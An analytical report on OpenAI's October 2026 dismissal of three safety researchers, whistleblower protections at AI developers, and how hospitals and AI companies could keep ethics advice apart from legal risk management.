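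OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. They replied on 8 October with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and answered the rumours about themselves one by one. The next day OpenAI said that its investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns (quoted in Welborn's *OpenAI Says Three Fired Safety Researchers Got The Boot*, 2026).

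| Question | OpenAI's public position | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| The reason | They broke clear policies on sensitive information | Balesni believes they put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests |
| Korbak and METR | It has not linked the dismissals to METR | OpenAI told Korbak, orally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was his job |
| Balesni and outside groups | No details | Board members and senior executives knew about the work, and he removed sensitive material before sharing documents |
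| Wang and an executive's email | No details | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, opened a message by accident and reported it within minutes |
| A press leak about OpenAI's model designs | No details | None of them was the source, and the article damaged their own work |
| A memo to the board | No details | OpenAI never raised it with them, and the rumour rests on a mistaken assumption |

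OpenAI has not denied that Korbak was supposed to talk to METR, and Wang admits opening a message meant for someone else. The two sides disagree about whether the contacts with outsiders went beyond what OpenAI allowed at the time, and about whether the company's stated reason was its real one.

The letter makes more cautious claims than some of its supporters do. Korbak and colleagues say they do not believe they exceeded the mandates of their jobs. They say Korbak made every effort to follow the rules, while OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation. Both statements could be true even if Korbak broke a rule by accident. They also describe OpenAI, until that week, as a place where staff could disagree openly, and mention a petition on AI development that 394 employees had signed. OpenAI tolerated that petition, so it did not punish every dissenter.

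OpenAI's account is harder to assess because it gives so little detail. The company told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but gave no specific reasons. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), the company says that it conducted a thorough investigation first. Without specifics, the researchers can't answer the charges and the public can't tell whether the undisclosed part is serious. OpenAI may still have good reasons to withhold the details, such as the former employees' privacy, the chance of a lawsuit, or the secrecy of the information.

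Critics saw hypocrisy in the timing. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, points out that OpenAI signed the White House Accord, which included a promise to work with outside evaluators, two days before the dismissals. Balesni said publicly that, according to OpenAI, he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. Turner is a former Google DeepMind researcher, and the group helps AI whistleblowers, so its members are not neutral. A company can also promise to share information through approved channels and still object when staff use others. OpenAI has not said whether it had told its staff which channels it approved.

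Representative Greg Casar called the dismissals outrageous and promised to demand an explanation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, was more careful. OpenAI had just warned more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents, but Nolan saw no clear sign that the researchers had shared anything about those incidents. Bloomberg had reported that some of the information concerned OpenAI's infrastructure architecture, which a company could reasonably want to protect.

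Little more has come out about the reasons for the dismissals. On 23 October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still presented the same two accounts. The researchers worried in the letter that OpenAI would use the dismissals to stop working with METR. That has not happened, at least in full, as the company signed a new agreement with METR and three other assessors in November. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would limit assessors' access, and the access it granted was narrower than Altman had promised.

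### Why the rules on talking to assessors matter

Suppose an assessor asks an engineer why the company dropped a safety test, and the engineer knows that a manager cut it to meet a launch date. If a written rule lets staff answer questions about testing, the engineer will probably tell the assessor. If the rule is unclear and three colleagues recently lost their jobs after dealing with outsiders, the engineer will probably suggest asking someone more senior. The assessor may then never learn that the test was cut to meet a launch date, and the company won't need to redact that information.

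Clear written rules would have helped whichever side is right about October. If the researchers broke a rule that everyone understood, OpenAI could have cited it without revealing any secrets. The rules would also have been the researchers' best defence if they had complied.

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A useful policy would name the assessors, list what staff may not tell them, and specify whom to ask in doubtful cases and how soon to expect an answer. It should also penalise mistakes less than theft, so that an employee who discloses one prohibited detail to an approved assessor and admits it gets a warning, while one who sends the same detail to a competitor is dismissed.

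Rules like these are hardest to write in an emergency, when assessors most need information. The company could agree in advance that, until it has written rules for a particular incident, the staff assigned to investigate it may discuss anything about it except a short list of secrets.

### The law in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, specifically protects safety staff at frontier AI developers. It also requires the larger developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, update the reporting employee monthly on any investigation, and tell their directors about reports every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

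SB 53 protects reports of danger only when the risk could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, a threshold that Sayidali and colleagues fairly criticise as too high. But it also protects reports that a developer has broken the law itself. Since the law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, an employee who reports a departure from the framework does not have to predict any deaths. The list of people the law covers is a bigger limitation. Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

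The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers far more people than SB 53, including contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff. They can report to their employer or go straight to a public authority. They may speak publicly if an authority fails to act in time, if the danger to the public is imminent, or if they have good reason to expect retaliation for reporting to the authority. Each country implements the directive through its own law, so the amount of compensation varies.

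The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even when nobody has broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August, and any bill that Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends in January 2027.

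| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered staff | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, trainees, shareholders, job applicants and former staff | Employees, and contractors too in the defence-bill version |
| Protected subject | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, or a substantial and specific danger |
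| Permitted recipients | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues who can investigate | The employer's reporting channel, public authorities and, in some cases, the public | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, and colleagues who can investigate |
| Remedies | Injunctions and legal fees; an employee would probably have to seek damages through other claims | Interim relief and full compensation under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, other damages and legal fees |

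Probably none of these would have protected Korbak's conversations with METR. Under SB 53 he would count as covered staff, and he might have argued that the Hugging Face attack revealed a catastrophic risk. But METR is a private organisation, and SB 53 protects only reports made to the government or inside the company. Nolan reports that Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, told his followers he knew of no law that protects disclosures to an outside safety group and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

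The federal bill would make the danger easier to show, but its list of recipients also leaves out METR. The EU rules wouldn't protect a confidential conversation with METR either, because it is neither a report to an authority nor a public statement. Those rules would also rarely help an employee based in California.

Balesni has a slightly better argument, because he says he discussed his work with board members and executives. If he told them about a danger that SB 53 covers, that report was protected, whatever he said to outsiders. He would still have to show that it contributed to his dismissal, and OpenAI could answer that it would have dismissed him over the information anyway. Wang accidentally opened an email, which is not a report, so she could rely on these laws only if she had separately raised a concern and could connect it to her dismissal.

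Bullock's caution is sensible if protection would extend to any group that calls itself a safety organisation. An employee could then give trade secrets to an activist, or to someone close to a competitor, and claim to be a whistleblower. But a legislature could extend protection to disclosures made to just one more group, assessors that have already signed a confidentiality agreement with the company. Companies could do something similar themselves under EU rules, which let an outside party run an employer's reporting channel. If a developer had its assessor run the channel, telling the assessor about a breach would count as an internal report.

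SB 53 may not last in its present form. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws. Unless Congress made an exception for whistleblower protections or passed its own, employees in California could have less protection than they do now.

### Company policies and Jacob Coxon's testimony

Companies also make their own promises. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in 2024, forbids retaliation against people who report in good faith and offers an anonymous hotline. That year Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. It promised that no such clause would stop anyone from publicly raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed.

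Anthropic's promise goes further than SB 53 in one respect, because it covers public criticism. Under it, Kokotajlo would not have had to make his choice. But it restricts only what the company can put in a contract, so it would not help an employee dismissed for mishandling information. OpenAI's ban on retaliation has a similar gap, because its policy on raising concerns does not apply if the company itself decides that the issue was trust. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied, and almost nobody outside the company can tell which account is true.

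Some staff avoid these problems by resigning first. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he posted his worries about unsafe practices on X. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and would testify to the New York City Council on 5 October. CBS News carried a video of testimony by an "Anthropic whistleblower", almost certainly Coxon, who repeated an earlier warning about AI.

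A warning can have influence even when the person giving it has no legal protection. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites a report that three senators were working on an AI safety bill largely because of Coxon's resignation. Coxon also faced the companies at the council hearing. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear only after the council's speaker, Julie Menin, warned that they could be subpoenaed.

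A colleague who still worked at Anthropic would have taken a greater risk by giving the same testimony. SB 53's list of recipients does not include city councils. California's general whistleblower law protects testimony before a public body, but only about a breach of the law. New York's law also covers a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and it counts elected local bodies as proper recipients. Two employees of the same company could therefore have different protection for identical testimony, depending on which state's law applied.

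Menin has proposed paying whistleblowers part of any fines that result from their reports. The money could make up for lost equity, but only if the company had broken a rule and the city collected a fine. Someone who warned about a lawful but dangerous practice would receive nothing.

### What a dismissal could cost

Unvested shares change the calculation. Suppose a safety researcher earns $350,000 a year and also has $3 million in unvested shares, which she will receive in equal parts over three years if she stays, or $1 million a year. She reports a danger, the company dismisses her, and she takes a job at a non-profit for $150,000 a year. Her case takes two years to decide.

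By then she has lost $400,000 in salary and $2 million in shares, or $2.4 million in total. How much she recovers depends mostly on whether the court counts the shares as back pay. The table leaves out interest, tax and changes in the share price.

| | Back pay covers salary only | Back pay includes shares |
|---|---|---|
| Her loss over two years | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| Ordinary back pay | $0.4 million | $2.4 million |
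| Double back pay, as in the federal bill | $0.8 million | $4.8 million |
| Double back pay multiplied by a 40 percent chance of winning | $0.32 million | $1.92 million |

If the court counts only salary, double back pay still leaves her $1.6 million short. If it counts the shares, she comes out ahead if she wins, but she needs at least a 50 percent chance of winning to break even on average. Whether she gets the third year's shares, worth another $1 million, depends on whether the court gives her the job back or awards money instead. If the company's value doubles while she waits, the shares she never received will be worth twice as much, so the two sides will also argue about which date to value them on.

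Under SB 53 she could recover her legal fees and perhaps get an injunction, but she would probably have to sue separately for wrongful dismissal to get her lost pay. An EU court could order full compensation without doubling it. In either place she would have to live for two years on a much smaller income.

Most employees know roughly what their shares are worth, so a statute that protects them should state that back pay includes unvested equity. Companies could do more by promising that shares keep vesting during a dispute, which would give a researcher less reason to keep quiet until the next batch vests.

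### Could tenure work for safety staff?

Permanent jobs would suit AI companies badly, because research priorities change within months and a company needs to be able to remove people who do poor work. If only safety staff had tenure, other employees would want their jobs relabelled as safety, and managers might avoid hiring safety researchers. Elliott's years in coffee shops also suggest that a guaranteed salary does not make colleagues listen.

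The more useful part of tenure is the hearing before a dismissal, which a company could adopt without offering lifetime jobs. Korbak says that a security guard took his badge and walked him out after a meeting at which OpenAI said it no longer trusted him.

Protection for dissenting staff would have to allow for security, which matters more at a frontier AI developer than in most university departments. An employee may know how to copy a model worth billions of dollars, or know of a weakness that criminals could exploit. Leaks can also harm safety work. Korbak and colleagues complained that a press leak about model designs had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. A company that suspects an employee of leaking cannot be expected to leave that person's access in place for months.

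The company can, however, cut off the employee's access on the first day and continue salary and vesting until a panel has heard the case. In the example above, a six-month process would cost the company $175,000 in salary and $500,000 in shares, though it could take back the shares if the panel found serious misconduct.

The company should not choose the whole panel, for the same reason it should not choose all its outside reviewers. Each side could pick one member, and those two could agree on a chair. The members would sign confidentiality agreements, read the company's evidence, and publish a short decision that leaves out the secrets. They would also need to be able to examine what happened before the alleged offence, because a real breach can serve as a pretext if the company usually overlooks such breaches by people who have not complained.

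Such a panel could have settled much of the October dispute. OpenAI's computer records should show whether Wang asked to have her access removed and how soon she reported the email. Dated copies of the rules would show what Korbak was allowed to tell METR at the time. Balesni's messages to executives would show how much they knew. The panel might have found that OpenAI was right, and the company could then have cited that finding instead of relying on its own statement.

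Hearings burden honest employers too. Managers would have to spend time on weak cases, and some employees would raise a safety concern just before a bad performance review. To limit this, the company could reserve the full process for dismissals over information handling or conduct, and for people who had recorded a concern before the company began its investigation. Even this could be expensive for a small developer, and a company might have to delay the hearing during a security incident until its investigators had finished.

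## Separating ethics advice from legal risk management

Lawyers and risk managers can affect safety work long before a researcher offends their employer and needs a hearing, by advising which questions to avoid, which findings to reword and whom to tell. They usually do this in good faith, because their job is to limit the organisation's liability. An ethicist's job is to work out what the organisation owes to the people it affects. Their advice is often the same, so the argument for separating the two roles depends on the cases where it differs.

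### A mistake the patient has not noticed

Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of a blood thinner. The patient bleeds, spends four extra days in hospital and recovers, believing that the bleeding was part of her illness. An ethicist would tell the hospital to inform her, because she may need further tests and the hospital may owe her money. A risk manager would see that she has no plans to sue and that learning of the error would give her a reason to. On a narrow view of legal risk, the safest course is to tell her that bleeding is a known complication of the drug, which is true but leaves her with a false belief about why she bled.

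From 1987, the Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, told patients about serious errors, including ones they would never have discovered, and offered compensation. Steve Kraman, the hospital's chief of staff, and Ginny Hamm, its lawyer, reported in *Risk Management: Extreme Honesty May Be the Best Policy* (1999) that the hospital faced more claims than most comparable ones but paid out less than most of them. Patients normally cannot sue VA doctors personally, so Lexington's doctors risked less by admitting mistakes than private doctors would.

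A lawyer helped run this policy, so lawyers don't always argue for silence. But lawyers and ethicists support such a policy for different reasons. If Lexington had paid out twice as much as its peers, a risk manager would have had good grounds to end the policy, while the ethicist's reasons for telling the patient would not have changed. Hospital staff may also fear blame if they disclose an error, even in organisations that promise not to blame them (Bouchard and Godard, 2026, *Ethical Issues of Risk Management Disclosure in Healthcare Networks*).

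*How Hospital Leaders and Risk Managers Can Nurture Ethics-Driven Lawyering* (McGrath, DeRenzo and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from intensive care. A patient with widespread cancer is dying on a ventilator. The doctors want to remove it and keep the patient comfortable, but a relative with the power to decide demands that they do everything possible. A doctor worried about a lawsuit calls the hospital's lawyer. If the lawyer answers that the relative has legal authority and that giving in would avoid a lawsuit, the doctors will probably stop arguing for what they think is best for the patient. McGrath and colleagues call this "nomicogenic harm", meaning harm caused by lawyers.

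A different lawyer could read the same law and answer that removing the ventilator is within the standard of care, that the relative's authority has limits, and that the risk of a lawsuit is low. This lawyer has estimated the risk, while the first one only looked for the way to avoid it. The relative may still be right about what the patient would have wanted. McGrath and colleagues therefore recommend a process that includes a second medical opinion, a committee review, and a chance to move the patient or go to court. (One of them, Jack Schwartz, discloses fees from a drug company for bioethics consulting.)

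### How hospitals keep the two apart

Hospital ethics committees grew partly out of a wish to avoid lawsuits. *It’s Worth What You Can Sell It for*, a survey of how hospitals employ ethicists, traces them to a 1976 ruling of the New Jersey Supreme Court on Karen Ann Quinlan, an unconscious young woman on a ventilator. The court wanted committees to resolve such cases before they reached a judge. Since 1992 the main body that accredits American hospitals has required them to have a way to handle ethical disputes, though not necessarily a committee.

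The best national figures come from Fox, Danis and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals*. They approached 600 general hospitals in 2017 and 2018, and 462 took part. They estimated that 86 percent of hospitals had an ethics consultation service, usually a small team that discusses cases with staff and advises them.

| People who give ethics consultations | Average share, rounded |
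|---|---|
| Doctors | 24% |
| Nurses | 23% |
| Social workers | 11% |
| Chaplains | 10% |
| Administrators | 9% |
| Lawyers | 3% |
| Professional ethicists | 2% |

Lawyers are therefore a small minority, but administrators, who must also protect the institution's interests, outnumber professional ethicists by more than four to one. Fox and colleagues did not count risk managers separately. The American Society for Health Care Risk Management advertises its course *The Risk-Ethicist* by saying that a risk manager often acts as the "de facto ethicist". This probably happens most in small hospitals, since about a quarter of those with fewer than 100 beds have no ethics service.

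An ethics service may report to the chief medical officer, to a committee of the medical staff or, in Catholic hospitals, to the executive in charge of the hospital's religious mission. The American Medical Association's *Ethics Consultation* (1997) advises services to adopt accountability policies that fit the medical staff's bylaws. All of these arrangements keep ethicists from reporting to the hospital's lawyers, but both groups can still answer to the same chief executive a level or two higher.

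Hospitals also disagree about whether lawyers should attend ethics committee meetings. Relias Media's *Hospital counsel* quotes Alexander Kon, who ran the ethics consultation service at the University of California, Davis, as saying that ethics and legal counsel were "completely separated" there. Lawyers and retired judges had served on the committee, but only as ordinary members. Kon asked the hospital's counsel for legal advice when a case needed it. Nancy King of Wake Forest University thought it usually unwise to let hospital lawyers or risk managers join in their official roles, though she had served with thoughtful ones who explained the law without trying to protect the hospital. Paula Goodman-Crews of Kaiser, a large health care provider, preferred lawyers from outside the hospital, such as academics.

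The consultants' written records may matter more than who takes part in the consultation. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, as quoted by the Catholic Health Association, expects consultants to document most cases that affect a patient's care in the patient's medical record. Fox and colleagues found that consultants did this in 81 percent of cases, up from 72 percent in 2000, and that about half of all cases had a detailed description. One hospital in seven never documented cases in the medical record. Patients generally have a legal right to see their records, so they and their lawyers can read a documented consultation without the hospital's lawyers deciding whether to release it.

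The VA has gone further than most hospital systems in giving ethics an organisation of its own, the National Center for Ethics in Health Care, which deals with questions about patient care, management and research. According to the Veterans Health Administration's *National Center for Ethics in Health Care* (2008), a designated official and a government lawyer, rather than the Center, advise staff on criminal conflict-of-interest law. So a doctor would ask an ethics consultant whether to keep treating a dying patient, but would ask a lawyer whether the law allows a gift from a drug company.

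The centre also developed a programme called IntegratedEthics, which Fox, Bottrell and colleagues present as a fundamental departure from the traditional approach (*IntegratedEthics*, 2010). Consultants enter cases in an electronic system, which helps the VA see trends, according to Relias Media's *VHA model to bring ethics into "organizational mainstream"*. If ten hospitals report the same dispute about feeding tubes, the VA can fix the policy behind it. However, the VA has not fully separated ethics advice from risk management. Its health service publishes its *Code of Integrity* through an Office of Oversight, Risk and Ethics, which combines the two at least in name. No one has compared the VA's advice with that of hospitals where lawyers run the ethics service.

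### The argument for including lawyers

An ethics committee that knows no law can recommend something illegal, or spend an hour on a question a statute has already settled. Kon thought that having counsel on a committee helped to prevent this. Lawyers can also dispel mistaken fears about the law, which only someone with legal knowledge can do with authority. McGrath and colleagues point out that clinicians usually have a poor understanding of the law. A doctor who wrongly believes that the law forbids removing a ventilator may keep a patient on it for weeks.

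An ethics committee may stop discussing the ethics once it hears the legal answer. McGrath and colleagues quote a bioethicist with legal training who found that once an audience knew about that training, everyone "just wanted to know what the law required". It would help if the committee first decided what it thinks the hospital owes the patient, and then asked the lawyer whether the law allows it and how large the risk is. The lawyer would not vote on or edit the recommendation. If the hospital then chose the legally safer course, everyone would know that it had overruled the ethics advice and why.

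### Google's review of sensitive papers

Google involved its lawyers much earlier. From about June 2020, it asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain subjects, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters report. These subjects included face analysis, the categorisation of people by race or politics, China, the oil industry and bias in Google's own services. This review was in addition to Google's existing check of papers for trade secrets.

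Reuters described several papers that reviewers had influenced. One showed that language models could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text, including a page from a Harry Potter book. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about it, and the researchers removed passages on how this might break copyright or European privacy law. Another paper covered systems that recommend content. A senior manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The draft had raised concerns that such systems could promote disinformation and unfair results. The published version instead said that they could promote accurate information and fairness, and it no longer mentioned Google products.

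The recommendation paper is the more troubling of these two cases. Computer scientists are not experts on copyright, so a lawyer can reasonably ask them to leave out legal conclusions, and the copyright paper still reported what the models did. In the recommendation paper, the sentence on the technology's effects changed from a warning to a promise. However, Reuters did not establish who wrote the new sentence, and the manager had also said that the authors need not hide from real challenges.

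Google declined to comment on the report. According to an internal page, seemingly harmless projects increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, said that month that the company supported research on AI ethics and was improving its review process. Margaret Mitchell, who then co-led the ethical AI team, warned of "a serious problem of censorship" if Google blocked papers for reasons other than quality. Reuters could not determine whether the paper behind Timnit Gebru's departure had gone through the same review.

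A review like this also makes it hard to tell which department objected. Authors can check a lawyer's claim that a sentence breaches a contract, but if a publicist on the same committee thinks the sentence makes the company look bad, the authors may hear only that the paper needs more work.

### Legal privilege

Legal privilege keeps confidential communications with lawyers for legal advice out of court and public view. The US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn* (1981) that privilege covers a company's lawyers' communications with ordinary employees as well as managers, because lawyers cannot advise a company without learning what its staff know. It also held that privilege protects the communications, not the facts in them. A car company may withhold an engineer's email to its lawyer about a faulty brake, but the engineer must still answer truthfully if asked under oath whether the brake was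 faulty.

Attorney-client privilege belongs to the company, so an engineer cannot waive it. It does not cover business advice from a lawyer. It also lapses under the crime-fraud exception when a client uses a lawyer's help to commit a crime, a fraud or, in some courts, other serious misconduct.

### Meta's research on young users

Lawyers' influence on research has been examined most closely in disputes over Meta. In September 2025, six current and former employees publicly accused the company of suppressing research on harm to children, especially in virtual reality. They had also reported their concerns to Congress and two federal agencies. Whistleblower Aid (2025), which represents them, said Meta had repeatedly deleted or doctored findings. According to *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025), the six alleged that lawyers began to screen, edit and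 sometimes veto sensitive studies after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked internal documents in 2021.

Ten U.S. senators (2025) gave further details from the disclosures in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. According to the letter, researchers needed extra review under a "Social Issues Protocol" to study subjects such as suicide, bullying or eating disorders, and they could not ask teenagers questions that might lead to a discussion of dieting or body image. Meta's spokeswoman, Dani Lever, called the allegations a false narrative built on selected examples and said the company stood by its researchers' work.

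Judge Yvonne Williams ruled on 23 October 2025, in *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, that Meta could not withhold four internal documents as privileged. The District of Columbia was suing Meta under its consumer protection law. Meta had handed over the documents, which included what its lawyers had written, and then demanded them back. They dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced related lawsuits.

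Williams found that lawyers had advised researchers to remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. Another document concerned efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health. Williams applied the crime-fraud exception but stressed that she had found only probable cause and had not decided whether Meta committed misconduct. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Williams refused to reconsider the ruling in January 2026, as Curley (2026) reported in *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*.

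Two California courts considered the same four documents and upheld the privilege. The federal court asked whether Meta had destroyed evidence. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, explains that Meta had kept versions of the disputed material from before and after the lawyers' advice. The court ordered Meta to produce these versions so that the plaintiffs could see every change without reading the advice. A Los Angeles judge held that privilege covers advice on the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as the company does not destroy evidence or conceal it in litigation.

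The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) discusses the Los Angeles ruling and makes the best case for Meta's side. Lawyers routinely read drafts and point out careless wording, such as one employee's guess presented as the company's conclusion, or a non-lawyer's remark that something "is negligence". If such advice counted as misconduct because it makes a lawsuit harder to win, companies would stop asking for it. The two business groups are right about careless wording, but their argument is less persuasive when lawyers advise removing a finding because investigators might read it, since the finding may be accurate.

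The District of Columbia Court of Appeals refused in July 2026 to overturn Williams's order. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the court would have intervened only if the record had indisputably ruled out her conclusion, so its refusal doesn't settle whether Williams was right. In August a federal judge in Oakland, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, distinguished instead between legal and business advice. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports her view that a lawyer who comments on ongoing research is giving business advice, which privilege does not protect. She planned to examine each communication separately and protected one document that consisted entirely of legal opinion.

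### Studies that nobody runs

If other courts follow Gonzalez Rogers, companies will find it harder to hide lawyers' edits. But under the Los Angeles ruling, a company may still let its lawyers steer research in private if it keeps the evidence. Courts check whether the evidence was kept but don't check whether researchers were free to choose their questions.

Comparing versions also works only if an earlier version exists. US Senator Grassley (2026) published a letter from lawyers for two Meta researchers, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge. According to the letter, managers told the researchers to avoid research that could expose Meta to liability under a children's online privacy law. That law imposes duties on some companies only if they actually know that a user is under 13. A lawyer who wants to limit liability may therefore prefer not to have child users counted, while an ethicist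 would want the count first, because protecting children requires knowing they are there.

Meta dismissed both researchers in 2026. Their lawyers call the dismissals retaliation for speaking to Congress and say that Meta told DeFriez it had eliminated his role in a reorganisation.

### Review at AI developers

There is less public evidence about AI developers, and most of it concerns commercial review. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research, with a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One employee said the company had blocked research showing that Google's Gemini model was less capable or less safe than its rivals. In December 2025 *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left the company, complaining that his team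 was becoming an advocacy arm. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects.

Neither report shows a lawyer rewriting a safety finding, but AI developers do use legal privilege to keep the reasons for their decisions private. Authors suing OpenAI over copyright asked why it had deleted two collections of books that it had used as training data. OpenAI's lawyers answered in 2025 that they did not believe there were any non-privileged reasons, according to a federal judge's ruling on the dispute (Stein, 2026). A company could in principle give the same answer if asked why it cancelled a safety test.

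### One finding, two routes

Suppose a researcher at an AI developer is testing a chatbot due for release in three weeks. She simulates 400 conversations with users who mention suicide, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 12 of them.

At a company that sends sensitive results through its lawyers, she reports this only to counsel. The lawyer asks her not to discuss it by email, then writes a memo about the result, the chance of a lawsuit and the wording of a possible warning, and marks it "privileged". The general counsel tells the head of the product that the legal team would like a warning on the first screen. The product head agrees without hearing the 3 percent figure. Six months later, the engineers building the next model don't know that the test exists.

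At a company that separates the two tasks, she enters the result and the transcripts in the safety team's log. The product head and the board committee that oversees safety receive the entry the same day. The product head thinks the simulated users are unrealistic and attaches a note explaining why. The committee asks for a second test before release. The lawyer reads the same entry and writes a separate, privileged memo on whether the law requires a warning.

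| | Memo through counsel | Safety team's own record |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns the figure | The lawyers, and anyone they decide to tell | The safety team, the product head, the lawyers and the board committee |
| Who can edit the account | The lawyer | The safety team, in a log that keeps every version; others can add notes |
| What a court can obtain | The transcripts and the researcher's testimony, but probably not the memo | The transcripts, her testimony, the log and the notes, but not the lawyer's separate advice |
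| What a regulator can obtain | Usually the same as a court, if it knows what to ask for | The log, through an ordinary demand for safety records |

A court can get the facts in both cases, so the memo gives less protection than many managers probably assume. Gonzalez Rogers might not protect it at all if the memo's main purpose was to decide how to launch a product. In practice, though, a grieving family would first have to find out that the test took place, and might then spend a long time arguing over the memo. Meta began reclaiming its four documents in March 2025, and the appeal court did not rule until July 2026.

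Congress might be able to obtain more privileged material than a regulator could. King & Spalding, a law firm, notes that the rules of a House oversight committee let its chair rule on claims of privilege and don't commit the committee to honouring them. But Loeb, Manners-Weber and Mather (2026), in *DC Circuit Undercuts Congress's Subpoena Power*, argue that a recent appeal court decision strengthens companies' right to withhold such material from Congress too.

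The bigger difference is inside the company, where the memo system keeps the people who could fix the model from learning how often it fails. The researcher also cannot correct a summary she never sees, which weakens her independence even if every lawyer involved is honest.

### What AI companies could copy from hospitals

AI safety teams could most usefully copy the consultation note, which ethicists write and lawyers do not control. A safety team would keep its findings in its own log, and lawyers would put their advice in a separate document. Lawyers could still ask for changes, since an engineer who writes that a model "violates consumer law" may be wrong. The team would accept corrections about the law but decide for itself whether to change a result. If an executive insisted on removing a result, the log would record who ordered the removal and when.

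The rule would also have to cover research proposals. Lawyers could object to a study on stated grounds, such as users' privacy, and the team would record both the objection and the study it had proposed. Otherwise, a company could follow the rule on edits and still block awkward research at the proposal stage.

A company can keep lawyers out of the log without publishing it. Some findings, such as instructions that help someone make a weapon, should stay secret, and the company can restrict access to them without claiming legal privilege. The team would also need quick legal advice, for example on whether a test breaks the law or whether the company must report an incident. Kon's arrangement at Davis, which keeps the two functions separate but in regular contact, would suit this well.

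The hospital precedent has limits. A patient can ask to see the record, but a chatbot's users have no equivalent file, so outsiders would see an AI company's log only through an assessor, a regulator or a lawsuit. Hospital ethicists also work on a much smaller scale, since the median service in the national survey handled three cases a year, and most concerned one patient's treatment. A finding that delays a frontier model could cost the company far more than any single case could cost a hospital, so the company's lawyers and executives would have a stronger motive to interfere.

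### When honesty becomes evidence

If the company releases the chatbot without fixing it, the log entry proves that the company knew about the danger. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms, and awarded the state $375 million. A cautious executive could conclude that it would cost less not to do the research at all. If the whistleblowers' account is right, Meta's lawyers took more control of sensitive studies because earlier ones had leaked.

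A company also takes a legal risk by staying ignorant, because courts can hold it liable for dangers it should have discovered. A log showing that the company found a problem, tested again and fixed it would help its defence. But a company cannot fix everything, and its lawyers will worry about the logged problems that nobody acted on.

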